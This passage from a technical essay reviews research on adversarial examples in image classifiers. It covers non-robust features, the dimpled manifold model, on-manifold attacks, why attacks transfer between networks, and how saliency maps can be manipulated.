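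Suppose $x_1$ has class means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, while $x_2$ has class means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The model gives them weights of 1 and 40. Alone, $x_2$ classifies 98% of cases correctly, compared with 84% for $x_1$, so training for accuracy favours using it. But the decision boundary is then only 0.125 from the centre of each class, compared with 1 if the model ignored $x_2$.

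To test whether real images contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues changed each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, because a picture of a dog may be labelled "cat". The team trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

One version of the experiment used a randomly chosen new class for each image, and the other used a fixed rule that gave all the images of one class the same wrong label. The fixed rule makes it harder to attribute the network's success on the test set to visible features. If the rule labelled dogs as cats, for example, a network that learned to recognise dogs by their ears would call every dog in the test set a cat.

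| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The result is hard to explain if the perturbations exploited only undetermined components. Suppose the data lay on a flat surface and every perturbation were perpendicular to it. The new network could learn to classify the training images by their perturbations, but unaltered test images would not vary in those directions, so it would do no better than chance. At least part of each perturbation must therefore resemble something that varies in real images and is related to their class. The argument is weaker if the surface is curved, because a direction that is normal to it at one image can be tangent to it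 at another.

Some of the success might also come from visible features, since an attack can slightly strengthen those of its target class. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this with a linear classifier that could use only ten features known to withstand small perturbations. It reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the random version, but only 6.81% after training on the fixed-rule version. The fixed-rule result of 43.7% is therefore stronger evidence than the random version's 63.3%.

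In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random version of the experiment on five medical image datasets. The new networks did much better than chance on all five. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, accuracy was 59%, compared with 11% for guessing.

Adversarial training, which discourages a network from using these faint patterns, lowered accuracy on PathMNIST from 89% to 76% but raised it from 25% to 46% on test images with added noise, blur and similar distortions. The patterns evidently carry real information about the label, but only when the images keep the fine detail of the training set. They may sometimes mislead a network even on unaltered photographs, since *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images on which robust models outperform standard ones.

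### Shared patterns and blind spots of single networks

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some that worked on one network but contained nothing a new network could learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs and measures how common they are.

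For each network they attacked, they trained four more from different random starting weights. They then measured how far each successful perturbation shifted the average output of the other four, relative to the typical difference between real images of the two classes. This is close to a direct test of the artefact criterion, because it checks whether the sensitivity disappears in other models trained on the same data.

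On CIFAR-10, the answer depended on the size of the attack. When pixels could change by at most 1/255, 51% of successful perturbations shifted the other networks by less than 5% of the typical difference. The share fell to 32% at 3/255 and 0.1% at 8/255. The smallest perturbations therefore often exploit a weakness of one network, while larger ones mostly exploit something that all five networks share.

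Crawford and colleagues also randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false class 95% of the time, while 86% of those designed not to affect the other networks returned to their original class. Training on this second kind gave only 11.3% accuracy in the random version of Ilyas and colleagues' experiment and 7.8% in the fixed-rule version, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for the ordinary kind. Crawford and colleagues add that real cases probably lie on a spectrum between the two.

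Melamed and Caruana showed that leftover starting weights are nearly perpendicular from one network to the next, so a perturbation that affects all five networks is unlikely to depend on them. It could still exploit an artefact, because networks of the same design can share a sensitivity that the data do not determine. For example, convolutional networks apply weights learned from digits to a constant grey border. Retraining with a different architecture would be a stronger test.

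Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether the faint patterns should count as features. They built one dataset with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones, and trained networks on each in four ways. One was ordinary supervised learning, and the other three used no labels, for example by having the network fill in hidden parts of an image. They then measured how well a simple classifier performed using what each network had learned, as a fraction of its performance for ordinary images.

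On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four scores was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the lowest scores were 0.67 and 0.13. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training. This reasonably limits how much we can learn about an image from these features, but it doesn't make them artefacts. Li and colleagues extracted them from supervised networks, and a feature can predict the label without helping to reconstruct the rest of a picture.

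### Low-variance features that a classifier needs

The artefact criterion distinguishes between features that vary little and features that a model could do without. An example from Haldar and colleagues' paper on on-manifold inseparability shows why this matters. The paper defines the manifold by variance alone, so when a classifier has to tell birds from insects, wing length is on the manifold and the beak is off it. But the two classes overlap in wing length, so even the best classifier must use the beak.

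The theory divides training into two phases. First, the loss falls quickly to the lowest level possible with the high-variance features alone. This level depends on how much the classes overlap in those features. Reducing the loss further requires the low-variance features and is much slower. If the overlap is small, the loss is already low at the end of the fast phase, so training can look finished when it isn't. If there is no overlap, the high-variance features are enough and the slow phase doesn't matter.

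This argument would explain why removing low-variance directions with principal component analysis does not make networks robust, a finding from earlier work that Haldar and colleagues cite. If those directions were merely redundant, removing them should help.

Ilyas and colleagues blame vulnerability on models that use faint patterns, while Haldar and colleagues blame it on models that have not learned to use low-variance features well enough. Both explanations can be right, though they seem opposed, because low variance is not the same as a small difference between classes. A beak is either present or absent, so a classifier that relies on it is hard to fool with small changes. The faint pattern in the Gaussian example differs by only 0.2 between the two class averages, so a small perturbation can reverse it.

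### Whether gradients mark informative pixels

Users of saliency maps often assume that the pixels with the largest gradients are the most informative. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli tested this in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) by ranking each image's pixels by gradient size. They made one copy of the dataset that kept only the top-ranked pixels and another that kept only the bottom-ranked ones, setting the rest to zero. They then trained a new network on each copy and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A positive difference means that large gradients mark the more informative pixels.

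For simple networks, the score was positive on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but on FashionMNIST it was no better than the score for a random ranking. For larger networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever each copy kept less than 40% of the pixels. In those cases, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. Shah and colleagues found the same with gradients of the loss, so the arbitrary shared function that can distort the gradient of a single logit does not explain the result. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets.

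This test can't be conclusive, because nobody knows for certain which features a network trained on real images has learned to use. So Shah and colleagues also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the class information was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. A handwritten 0 or 1 in one block determines the class, and the other block contains the same meaningless square pattern in every image. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

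Networks classified 99.99% of these images correctly, and blanking out the meaningless block almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They concluded that an image's gradient also highlights places where other images have informative features, which they call feature leakage.

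They proved that it occurs in a simplified case. Suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 and gives the label, and the other nine are zero. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a maximum-margin solution whose gradient is equally large on all five positions that can hold the signal and zero on the other five. A saliency map would correctly rule out the positions that never matter, but it couldn't show which position mattered for a given input.

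The map still accurately shows the network's sensitivity. Adding a signal to one of the other four positions would change the output, even though no input in the data has two signals. An attacker could change all five positions at once, which under an ℓ∞ limit is five times as effective as changing only the position that holds the signal.

### Where to draw the manifold

Feature leakage is hard to classify with the artefact criterion, because the result depends on whether one describes the data locally or globally. The ten-number dataset contains only ten different inputs. Around any single input the data do not vary, so the relevance of the other four positions is an artefact. Across the whole dataset, however, all five positions vary. Principal component analysis therefore places the entire gradient within the subspace that contains the data, and the relevance is not an artefact. The local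 description is useful for finding out what could realistically change in one input, and the global one for comparing different inputs.

Real images vary at least a little in most directions, so almost no relevance could vanish without changing some output. Applied strictly, the criterion would find hardly any artefacts. Counting only the directions that account for, say, 95% of the variance would let it find more, but some of the excluded directions might, like the beak, decide the hard cases.

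It is better to set a tolerance for changes in the output. Removing an independent feature with weight $w$ and standard deviation $s$ typically changes the output by about $|w|\,s$. For the feature with a standard deviation of 0.001 that acquired a weight of 10 from noise, the change is 0.01. For the faint pattern in the Gaussian example, which has a weight of 40 and an overall standard deviation of about 0.11, the change is about 4.5. With a tolerance of 0.1, the noisy weight is an artefact and the faint pattern is not, although both have large gradients. A small typical change can still hide a feature that matters only in rare cases, so one should also check the largest change.

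Even with a tolerance, whether a sensitivity counts as genuine or as an artefact depends on the data used. A pixel that is constant in one hospital's scans may vary in another's. A large weight on that pixel is an artefact for the first hospital's data, but at the second it will change predictions even without an attacker.

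## Whether real attacks leave the data manifold

A gradient attack follows the whole input gradient, so if most of that gradient is normal to the data manifold, the attack moves the input mostly off the manifold. When the data lie in a flat subspace, initial weights that training leaves unchanged produce this kind of gradient. This is harder to check for ordinary photographs, because researchers have to estimate the manifold they lie on.

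### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposes that training has two phases. In the first, usually fast phase, the decision boundary moves until it lies almost flat against the data manifold. In the second, the boundary slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side.

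We can picture images of cats and guacamole as dots on a horizontal sheet in the middle of a room. Shamir and colleagues expect the boundary between them to be a second, nearly horizontal sheet that passes just below the cats and just above the guacamole, rather than the vertical wall one might imagine. Every cat then has a region just beneath it that the network labels "guacamole", although nothing there looks like guacamole.

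The proposed explanation is that training pushes the boundary towards the data from both sides. If the boundary starts above the sheet, the network labels everything on the sheet "guacamole". The misclassified cats then push the boundary down, while the correctly classified guacamole pictures hardly push it. If the boundary starts below, the misclassified guacamole pictures push it up. If the network's output also changes steeply in the vertical direction, a slight bend in the boundary is enough to separate neighbouring pictures. This would explain why successful perturbations are small and why they look like noise rather than the other class.

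Shamir and colleagues saw both phases in small networks trained on points along a line in a plane, and on points in a plane in three-dimensional space. For CIFAR-10 they could only track the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. That fits the model, but the distance would also fall if the boundary approached along the manifold.

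### Comparing attacks with a random direction

Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. Slightly changing one number in the code moves the decoded image in one tangent direction. They split ordinary many-step attacks into parts along the manifold (tangent) and perpendicular to it (normal), and also ran attacks restricted to one or the other. In the table, the shares of squared length are calculated from the average length ratios they report, and the last two columns compare each restricted attack with an unrestricted one.

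| Dataset | Tangent directions | Attack's squared length along the manifold | Same share for a random vector | Distance needed along the manifold | Distance needed perpendicular to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.64 times | 1.03 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 6.23 times | 1.01 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 3.3% | 2.4% | 5.70 times | 1.02 times |

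Shamir and colleagues found that more than 90% of each attack's squared length was perpendicular to the estimated manifold, and that an attacker who could only move perpendicular to it did almost as well. But a random vector would also be mostly perpendicular to the manifold, because the manifold has so few dimensions. Compared with a random vector, the attacks on MNIST and ImageNet lay more along the manifold, and only those on CIFAR-10 lay less. Shamir and colleagues report this baseline too, and suggest that MNIST is an exception because even a linear classifier can handle it.

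The distances also follow from simple geometry. If a share $s$ of the gradient's squared length is tangent to the manifold, a linear model predicts that an attack along the manifold must go $1/\sqrt{s}$ times as far as an unrestricted one. The predicted ratios are 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5, close to the measured values. The results are therefore good evidence that attacks mostly leave the manifold, but only weak evidence that training turns the gradient away from it, as it would have to if the decision boundary lay flat against the data.

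The estimate of the manifold is also rough. Shamir and colleagues computed the tangent directions at the reconstructed image, which for CIFAR-10 was an average ℓ2 distance of 7.88 from the original. The attacks moved the image only about 0.30. If the manifold curves noticeably between the original and the reconstruction, the tangent directions are partly wrong, which would pull the measured shares towards those of a random vector.

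The directions still have some meaning. In an attack that changed the prediction from 8 to 2, the tangent part darkened pixels in the two loops, as if to open them. In one that changed it from plane to ship, the tangent part coloured the grass blue. The normal parts were hard to interpret.

### Attacks that stay on the manifold

An attack can fool a network without leaving the data manifold. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied classifiers of points on two concentric spheres, where the manifold is known, and found adversarial examples on the spheres. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) looked for on-manifold adversarial examples in images in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*.

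Stutz and colleagues used several datasets, including FONTS, which contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letters, and its settings describe the manifold exactly. The researchers ran ordinary ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3, then searched for the settings that would produce the letter closest to each altered image. They almost always got the original image back, so the attacks had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. Attacks on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, also left at nearly a right angle when the researchers estimated the manifold from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

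With the typeface and letter fixed, only six settings can vary, while each image has 784 pixels. A random perturbation would therefore have about 99.6% of its length perpendicular to the surface, so this test could hardly have come out differently.

They also give a theoretical reason for attacks to leave the manifold at a right angle. A well-trained classifier has a loss near zero all over the manifold, so the quickest way to raise the loss is to leave it. This argument is exact only if the loss is perfectly constant along the manifold. With two classes, the gradient of the loss points along the same line as the gradient of the margin, however small the loss is. The margin could vary between 10 and 20 along the manifold while the loss stayed near zero, which would give the gradient of the loss a tangent component.

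To build attacks that stay on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate image generator for each class. An encoder turned each image into a code of ten numbers, and a decoder turned codes back into images. The attack changed each number by up to 0.3 to raise the classifier's loss, then decoded the result. Because each decoder was trained on only one class, the new image should still belong to that class. They tried this on 2,500 test images per experiment. On FONTS, they also directly attacked the true settings used to generate the images.

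Such attacks were significantly harder to find than ordinary ones, but they existed on every dataset. Some removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the generators were too crude for most of the results to look realistic.

Stutz and colleagues then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, training five networks at each size. As the number grew, the success rate of attacks restricted to the manifold fell along with the ordinary test error, while the success rate of unrestricted attacks barely changed. They conclude that adversarial examples on the manifold are generalisation errors, which more data can correct. The link between these attacks and test error was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated images were less like real mistakes.

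This is better evidence for the off-manifold account than the angles are. If training data don't determine the normal component, more data of the same kind should correct the network's behaviour along the manifold but have little effect on its behaviour in directions normal to the manifold.

### How much of the input space a class fills

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs, whether or not they resemble anything, to which a network gives that class more than 90% probability. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability passes 90%.

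They measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ along the principal directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 8, 1 and 1, the ratio is about 1.5, because most of the variance is in one direction.

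The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a $d$-dimensional set, the ratio $\mu$ of the longer distance to the shorter exceeds any value $m \geq 1$ with probability $m^{-d}$. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first, but in 20 dimensions it is only about 3.5% further. The method estimates $d$ from the observed ratios. The number of samples it needs grows exponentially with $d$, so for large $d$ it gives only a lower bound.

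For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, each class had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For real images of a class, the two measures were about 10 and 20. A standard ImageNet network had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real images. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave equally high values for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

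Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions comes close to every point in the input space. They illustrate this with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed randomly in a $D$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. On average, each of the $D - d$ missing dimensions adds 1/6 to the squared distance from a random point. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

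If high-dimensional class regions explain vulnerability, robust networks should have lower-dimensional ones. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. Robust accuracy is the share of test images a network still classifies correctly under a set of strong ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. Even in the most robust networks, the dimension was still about 250 by participation ratio and about 150 by the neighbour estimate. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from random noise to the class region rose from near zero to about 600. Samples became recognisable only for the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced a recognisable deer, dog and horse, whose classes had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140.

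The figure of 3,060 partly reflects the sampling method. For any continuous network, even a robust one, the inputs that exceed 90% probability form a region with the full 3,072 dimensions. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, and these samples began as noise. A million samples of pure noise would score about 3,063. The standard network's result therefore mainly shows that a tiny change to almost any noise image is enough to make the network classify it as a cat.

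That is still striking, and it fits the dimpled manifold model, in which each class occupies a vast region above or below the data. But it means the dimension and the distance are not independent measurements. With a robust network, the search has to move further from the noise, which gives the samples more structure and so lowers their dimension.

Salvatore and colleagues consider the manifold account incomplete because Stutz and colleagues found adversarial examples on the manifold. Salvatore and colleagues propose that a class region that fills the input space passes close to every image, and that the nearby points may be on or off the manifold. The examples Stutz and colleagues found show that not all adversarial examples leave the manifold, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that most do, since they were harder to find and became rarer with more data.

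Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues provide some independent support for the idea that every class is nearby. They found that forcing a network to choose a particular wrong class takes only modestly more distortion than making it choose any wrong class, and that the gap narrows as images get larger.

### Fifty directions to the boundary

The nearest point on the decision boundary shows only one way to change a prediction. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for others. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, they found the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed the prediction. They then repeatedly searched for the smallest such perturbation perpendicular to all the previous ones, for up to 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random mixtures of these directions.

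The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each further direction, and most of the increase came in the first few. For ordinary networks, the perturbations became visible only after the fiftieth direction. Between the chosen directions, the boundary was usually about as close, though occasionally much further away. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial examples do not lie in rare, isolated pockets.

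A linear classifier with ten classes has only nine independent margin gradients, so the search would run out of useful directions after nine. In a real network, the gradient at the image describes one short route to the boundary, and a saliency map leaves out many others nearly as short.

Paiton and colleagues did not split the 50 directions into tangent and normal parts, but comparing dimensions gives a partial answer. Pope and colleagues estimated that the CIFAR-10 manifold has at most 26 dimensions. If that is right, any 50-dimensional subspace contains at least 24 independent directions that are exactly normal to the manifold, and the decision boundary is probably close along many of them. If the manifold has 50 or more dimensions, as some estimation methods would suggest, the subspace need not contain any normal directions.

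### Why attacks carry over to other networks

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi traced large normal components to leftover starting weights. In a separate paper, Melamed and Caruana showed that these leftover weights are nearly perpendicular between networks, so attacks that exploit them should not transfer. To first order, an ℓ2 attack built on one network and used on another has a fraction of the effect of an equally long attack built on the second network, and that fraction is the cosine similarity of the two networks' gradients.

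Suppose two CIFAR-10 networks have the same tangent component, unrelated normal components and the 3.2% tangent share that Shamir and colleagues measured. The similarity would be about 0.03, so an attack would have to be about 31 times as long to fool the second network as to fool the first. A standard ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, only about six times that of the shortest successful attack, so transfer should be rare.

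In practice, attacks often transfer from one model to another. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, points out that other models often misclassify the same altered image and even choose the same wrong class, though one would not expect separately written programs to share a bug. Shamir and colleagues describe transfer between networks with different designs, sizes, starting weights and training examples as the main open problem for their model. But transfer is far from perfect. In experiments by Stutz and colleagues, transferred attacks succeeded significantly less often than attacks built on the target network.

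Whether an attack leaves the manifold matters to attackers who cannot see the target network. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that the off-manifold part of an attack exploits peculiarities of the network it was built on and does not work on others. The proposed method pulls the altered image towards the manifold during the attack while keeping the perturbation within its size limit. The off-manifold part would be expected to be specific to one network if it came from initial weights that training left unchanged. However, this explains only why some attacks fail to transfer, not why others succeed.

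The best-supported explanation is that networks learn the same faint but predictive patterns from the data. The main evidence is that Ilyas and colleagues' networks learned to classify normal images after training on altered, wrongly labelled ones. This training hardly worked with the perturbations that Crawford and colleagues designed not to transfer.

Crawford and colleagues found that larger attacks nearly always affect other networks, but this is weaker evidence. They counted any shift above 5% of the typical difference between classes as an effect, and a large enough attack would produce such a shift even if the networks' gradients were only slightly similar.

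Shamir and colleagues explain Ilyas and colleagues' experiment geometrically, without such patterns. The attack moves cat images down through the boundary and guacamole images up through it, so each image's wrong label matches the side where it lands. A second network then fits a boundary to the moved images. If the new boundary bends in the directions they moved, it passes just below the original cats and just above the original guacamole, so the second network classifies normal images correctly.

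However, a flat boundary at the height of the original sheet would also separate the altered images, and it would be twice as far from each of them as the warped boundary. Every normal image would then lie exactly on the flat boundary, so the second network would classify them no better than chance. The geometric interpretation therefore depends on training producing the warped boundary rather than the simpler flat one.

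Networks can also have similar normal components because they learn the same patterns. In Haldar and colleagues' theory, any network that learns the small offsets between clusters gets a similar normal component, whatever its starting weights. Mackey and colleagues found the normal component highly informative in trained language models, which would be surprising if it were only left over from random starting weights.

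Shared patterns may not explain all adversarial vulnerability. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Ilyas and colleagues accept that overfitting and high dimension can also make a model vulnerable, and that a model doesn't necessarily learn every useful pattern in its data.

Shared architecture could also explain why some attacks transfer between networks of the same type, since it can make two convolutional networks sensitive to the same blank border pixels. It does not explain transfer between different types unless they share some other built-in bias.

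Another possibility, proposed by Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin and summarised by Salvatore and colleagues, is that the decision boundary tilts until it lies close to the data along directions in which the data vary little. Advani and Saxe's formula for linear models suggests that two networks could share this tilt because they fit the same noise when trained on the same examples, even though what remains of their starting weights differs.

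This example uses 10,000 examples, the same training time as before and starting weights of typical size 0.036. If a feature has no real effect and its standard deviation is 0.01, the leftover part of its weight after training is about 0.032 and the noise part is about 0.095. The weights of two separately started models would then have a correlation of about 0.9. If the standard deviation is 0.001 instead, the noise part is only 0.01 and the correlation falls to about 0.07. Features could therefore support transfer if they vary a little, but not if they hardly vary at all.

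This calculation is for a linear model, and direct evidence from deep networks is lacking, but it suggests a test. Networks trained on separate sets of examples share neither the noise nor the starting weights, so attacks that exploit fitted noise should transfer only between networks with the same training set. Some attacks do transfer between networks trained on different examples, so fitted noise cannot be the whole explanation.

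## Explanations that change when the input barely changes

An attacker can also change the explanation of a prediction without changing the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for small perturbations that keep the predicted class but alter the saliency map as much as possible. In their example, a doctor uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy. The maps for two scans that look identical and get the same diagnosis could then highlight different places.

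The attacks used 512 ImageNet images that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. The attribution methods were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its value for a reference input. The similarity between two maps was the number of pixels that appeared in the top 1,000 of both.

Even random noise changed this ranking. When every pixel moved up or down by 8 brightness steps at random, the average overlap fell below 30% for all three methods. Perturbations designed to change the map had a larger effect. One kind lowered the scores of the top pixels, and another moved the map's centre of mass. A third raised the scores in a chosen region, so the map for a picture of a truck highlighted a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

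Random noise changed the maps less than the overlap in their top 1,000 pixels suggests. An ImageNet picture has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share about 2% of their top 1,000 by chance, and two maps can highlight the same object without sharing many individual pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues note that the noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. The designed perturbations are stronger evidence of fragility because they moved the highlighted region elsewhere.

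Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose what the new map should look like. If $h$ is the map, $h^t$ the target and $p$ the vector of class probabilities, they used gradient descent to find an image $x'$ close to $x$ that minimises

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\, \|p(x') - p(x)\|^2$$

The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second, with weight $\gamma$, keeps the output the same. The target was the map of another picture, so a photograph of a dog could get the map of a cat photograph. The experiments tested six attribution methods on 100 images each, using VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network. The new maps closely resembled their targets, the predicted class never changed, and the class probabilities typically moved by about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

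Anders and colleagues achieved something similar by altering the model. Here the model stays unchanged, so an auditor who checks it would find nothing wrong.

### Why the map changes

The input gradient changes at a rate given by the function's second derivatives. If $H$ is the matrix of these derivatives, called the Hessian, then for a small perturbation $\delta$

$$g(x + \delta) - g(x) \approx H \delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}$$

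In a linear model $H$ is zero, so every input has the same map. When a function has high curvature (large second derivatives), the map can be very different for two nearby inputs.

Both Ghorbani and colleagues and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* illustrate this with a single neuron, $f(x) = \phi(w \cdot x)$, where $\phi$ is a smooth nonlinear function. Its gradient is $\phi'(w \cdot x)\, w$, which gives the bound

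$$\|g(x') - g(x)\|_2 \le \max|\phi''| \; \|w\|_2^2 \; \|x' - x\|_2$$

The example is too simple to explain the attacks, though. The gradient of a single neuron is always a multiple of $w$, so a perturbation can make the whole map brighter or dimmer but can't change any feature's share of it. Ghorbani and colleagues rescale their maps to sum to 1, which would remove even that difference. To change the features' shares, an attacker needs at least two neurons with different weights.

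A small example is $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, which a ReLU network (one built from neurons of the form $\max(0, t)$) can compute as $x_2 + \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$. The output is 1.01 at both $(1.01, 1)$ and $(1, 1.01)$, but the gradient is $(1, 0)$ at the first point and $(0, 1)$ at the second. Moving the input by 0.014 shifts all the relevance from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

All ReLU networks behave like this to some extent because they are piecewise linear. Sarpong and Commey explain that the attribution jumps at the border between two linear pieces but the output does not, which is why the attribution can change while the prediction stays the same. Inside each piece the second derivatives are zero, so an attacker can't use them to find a perturbation. Both teams therefore found their perturbations on a smooth approximation of the network, then confirmed that these worked on the original.

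The map and the prediction generally change fastest in different directions. Ghorbani and colleagues showed this for a two-layer network whose neurons have perpendicular weights. The prediction changes fastest along a weighted sum of all the neurons' weights, while the map does so along the weights of a single neuron. They also compared these directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and describe them as perpendicular. This is weaker evidence of a special relationship, because two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular anyway.

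### A bound on the change

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the problem geometrically. All the inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. (This surface belongs to the model and is not the data manifold.) If the gradient turns while the output stays constant, the surface must be curved. Let $h$ be the gradient rescaled to length 1, and let $p$ and $p_0$ be two nearby inputs on the surface. Their theorem states that

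$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\|_2 \ \le\ |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \ \le\ \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the shortest route between the two inputs along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's greatest curvature in the neighbourhood. The map can turn by at most the greatest curvature times this distance. If the surface is very crumpled, two inputs that look almost the same can be far apart along it, so their maps can differ a lot.

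The second inequality applies to networks that replace ReLU with a smooth function called softplus:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(t) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log\left(1 + e^{\beta t}\right)$$

Softplus rounds off ReLU's corner at zero, and it gets closer to ReLU as $\beta$ grows. Softplus's second derivative is at most $\beta/4$, so the network's second derivatives are at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weights. Dividing by the smallest length of the gradient nearby gives a limit on the curvature. The constant $C$ is therefore large where the gradient is short, because a small change can turn a short vector through a large angle. The bound gives no limit for ReLU itself, where $\beta$ is infinite.

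Dombrowski and colleagues propose keeping the original network for predictions but computing the explanation with softplus and a $\beta$ of around 1. The table shows the effect on the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$.

| Version | Map at $(1.01, 1)$ | Map at $(1, 1.01)$ | Output at both points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 1.01 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | $(0.73, 0.27)$ | $(0.27, 0.73)$ | 1.013 |
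| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | $(0.52, 0.48)$ | $(0.48, 0.52)$ | 1.07 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | $(0.502, 0.498)$ | $(0.498, 0.502)$ | 1.70 |

In experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues, lowering $\beta$ brought the maps of manipulated images back towards the original explanations. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, but this worked much less well. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while softplus needs one. The team explained the similarity by proving that, for a single neuron, averaging the ReLU gradient over a suitable kind of noise gives exactly a softplus gradient.

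With $\beta = 1$ the map is very stable, but it explains a function that outputs 1.70 where the original outputs 1.01, as the last column of the table shows. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba et al., 2025) calls the resulting difference between the two functions' explanations an explanation gap.

The substitution can sharply reduce a deep network's accuracy. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, put softplus with $\beta = 1$ into a trained ResNet50, a common image classifier, and its accuracy on a ten-class task fell from 77% to 10%. A map computed that way would explain a network that does no better than guessing. VGG-16 may tolerate the change better, but anyone who uses the method should check the smoothed network's accuracy first. Training with softplus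 from the start avoids the problem, because the same network then makes the prediction and supplies the gradient.

### Stable maps and relevant features

High curvature and undetermined components are separate problems, and a model can have either one without the other.

The earlier model $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_3$, with $x_3 = 0$ in all the data, is linear, so its map is $(1, 0, 3)$ for every input. The map would get a perfect score on any test of stability, yet it ranks $x_3$ highest, even though that feature never varies in the data. The imaginary bank's disguised model is also linear, so its misleading explanation would be just as stable.

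Now suppose the data fill the same plane but the model is $\max(x_1, x_2)$. The model ignores $x_3$, so its gradient has no normal component. Near the line $x_1 = x_2$, a tiny change in the input can change the map completely. This instability is not an off-manifold artefact, because any model with the same outputs on the data would have the same tangent component on either side of the line. It accurately reflects the model, which switches from one feature to the other there.

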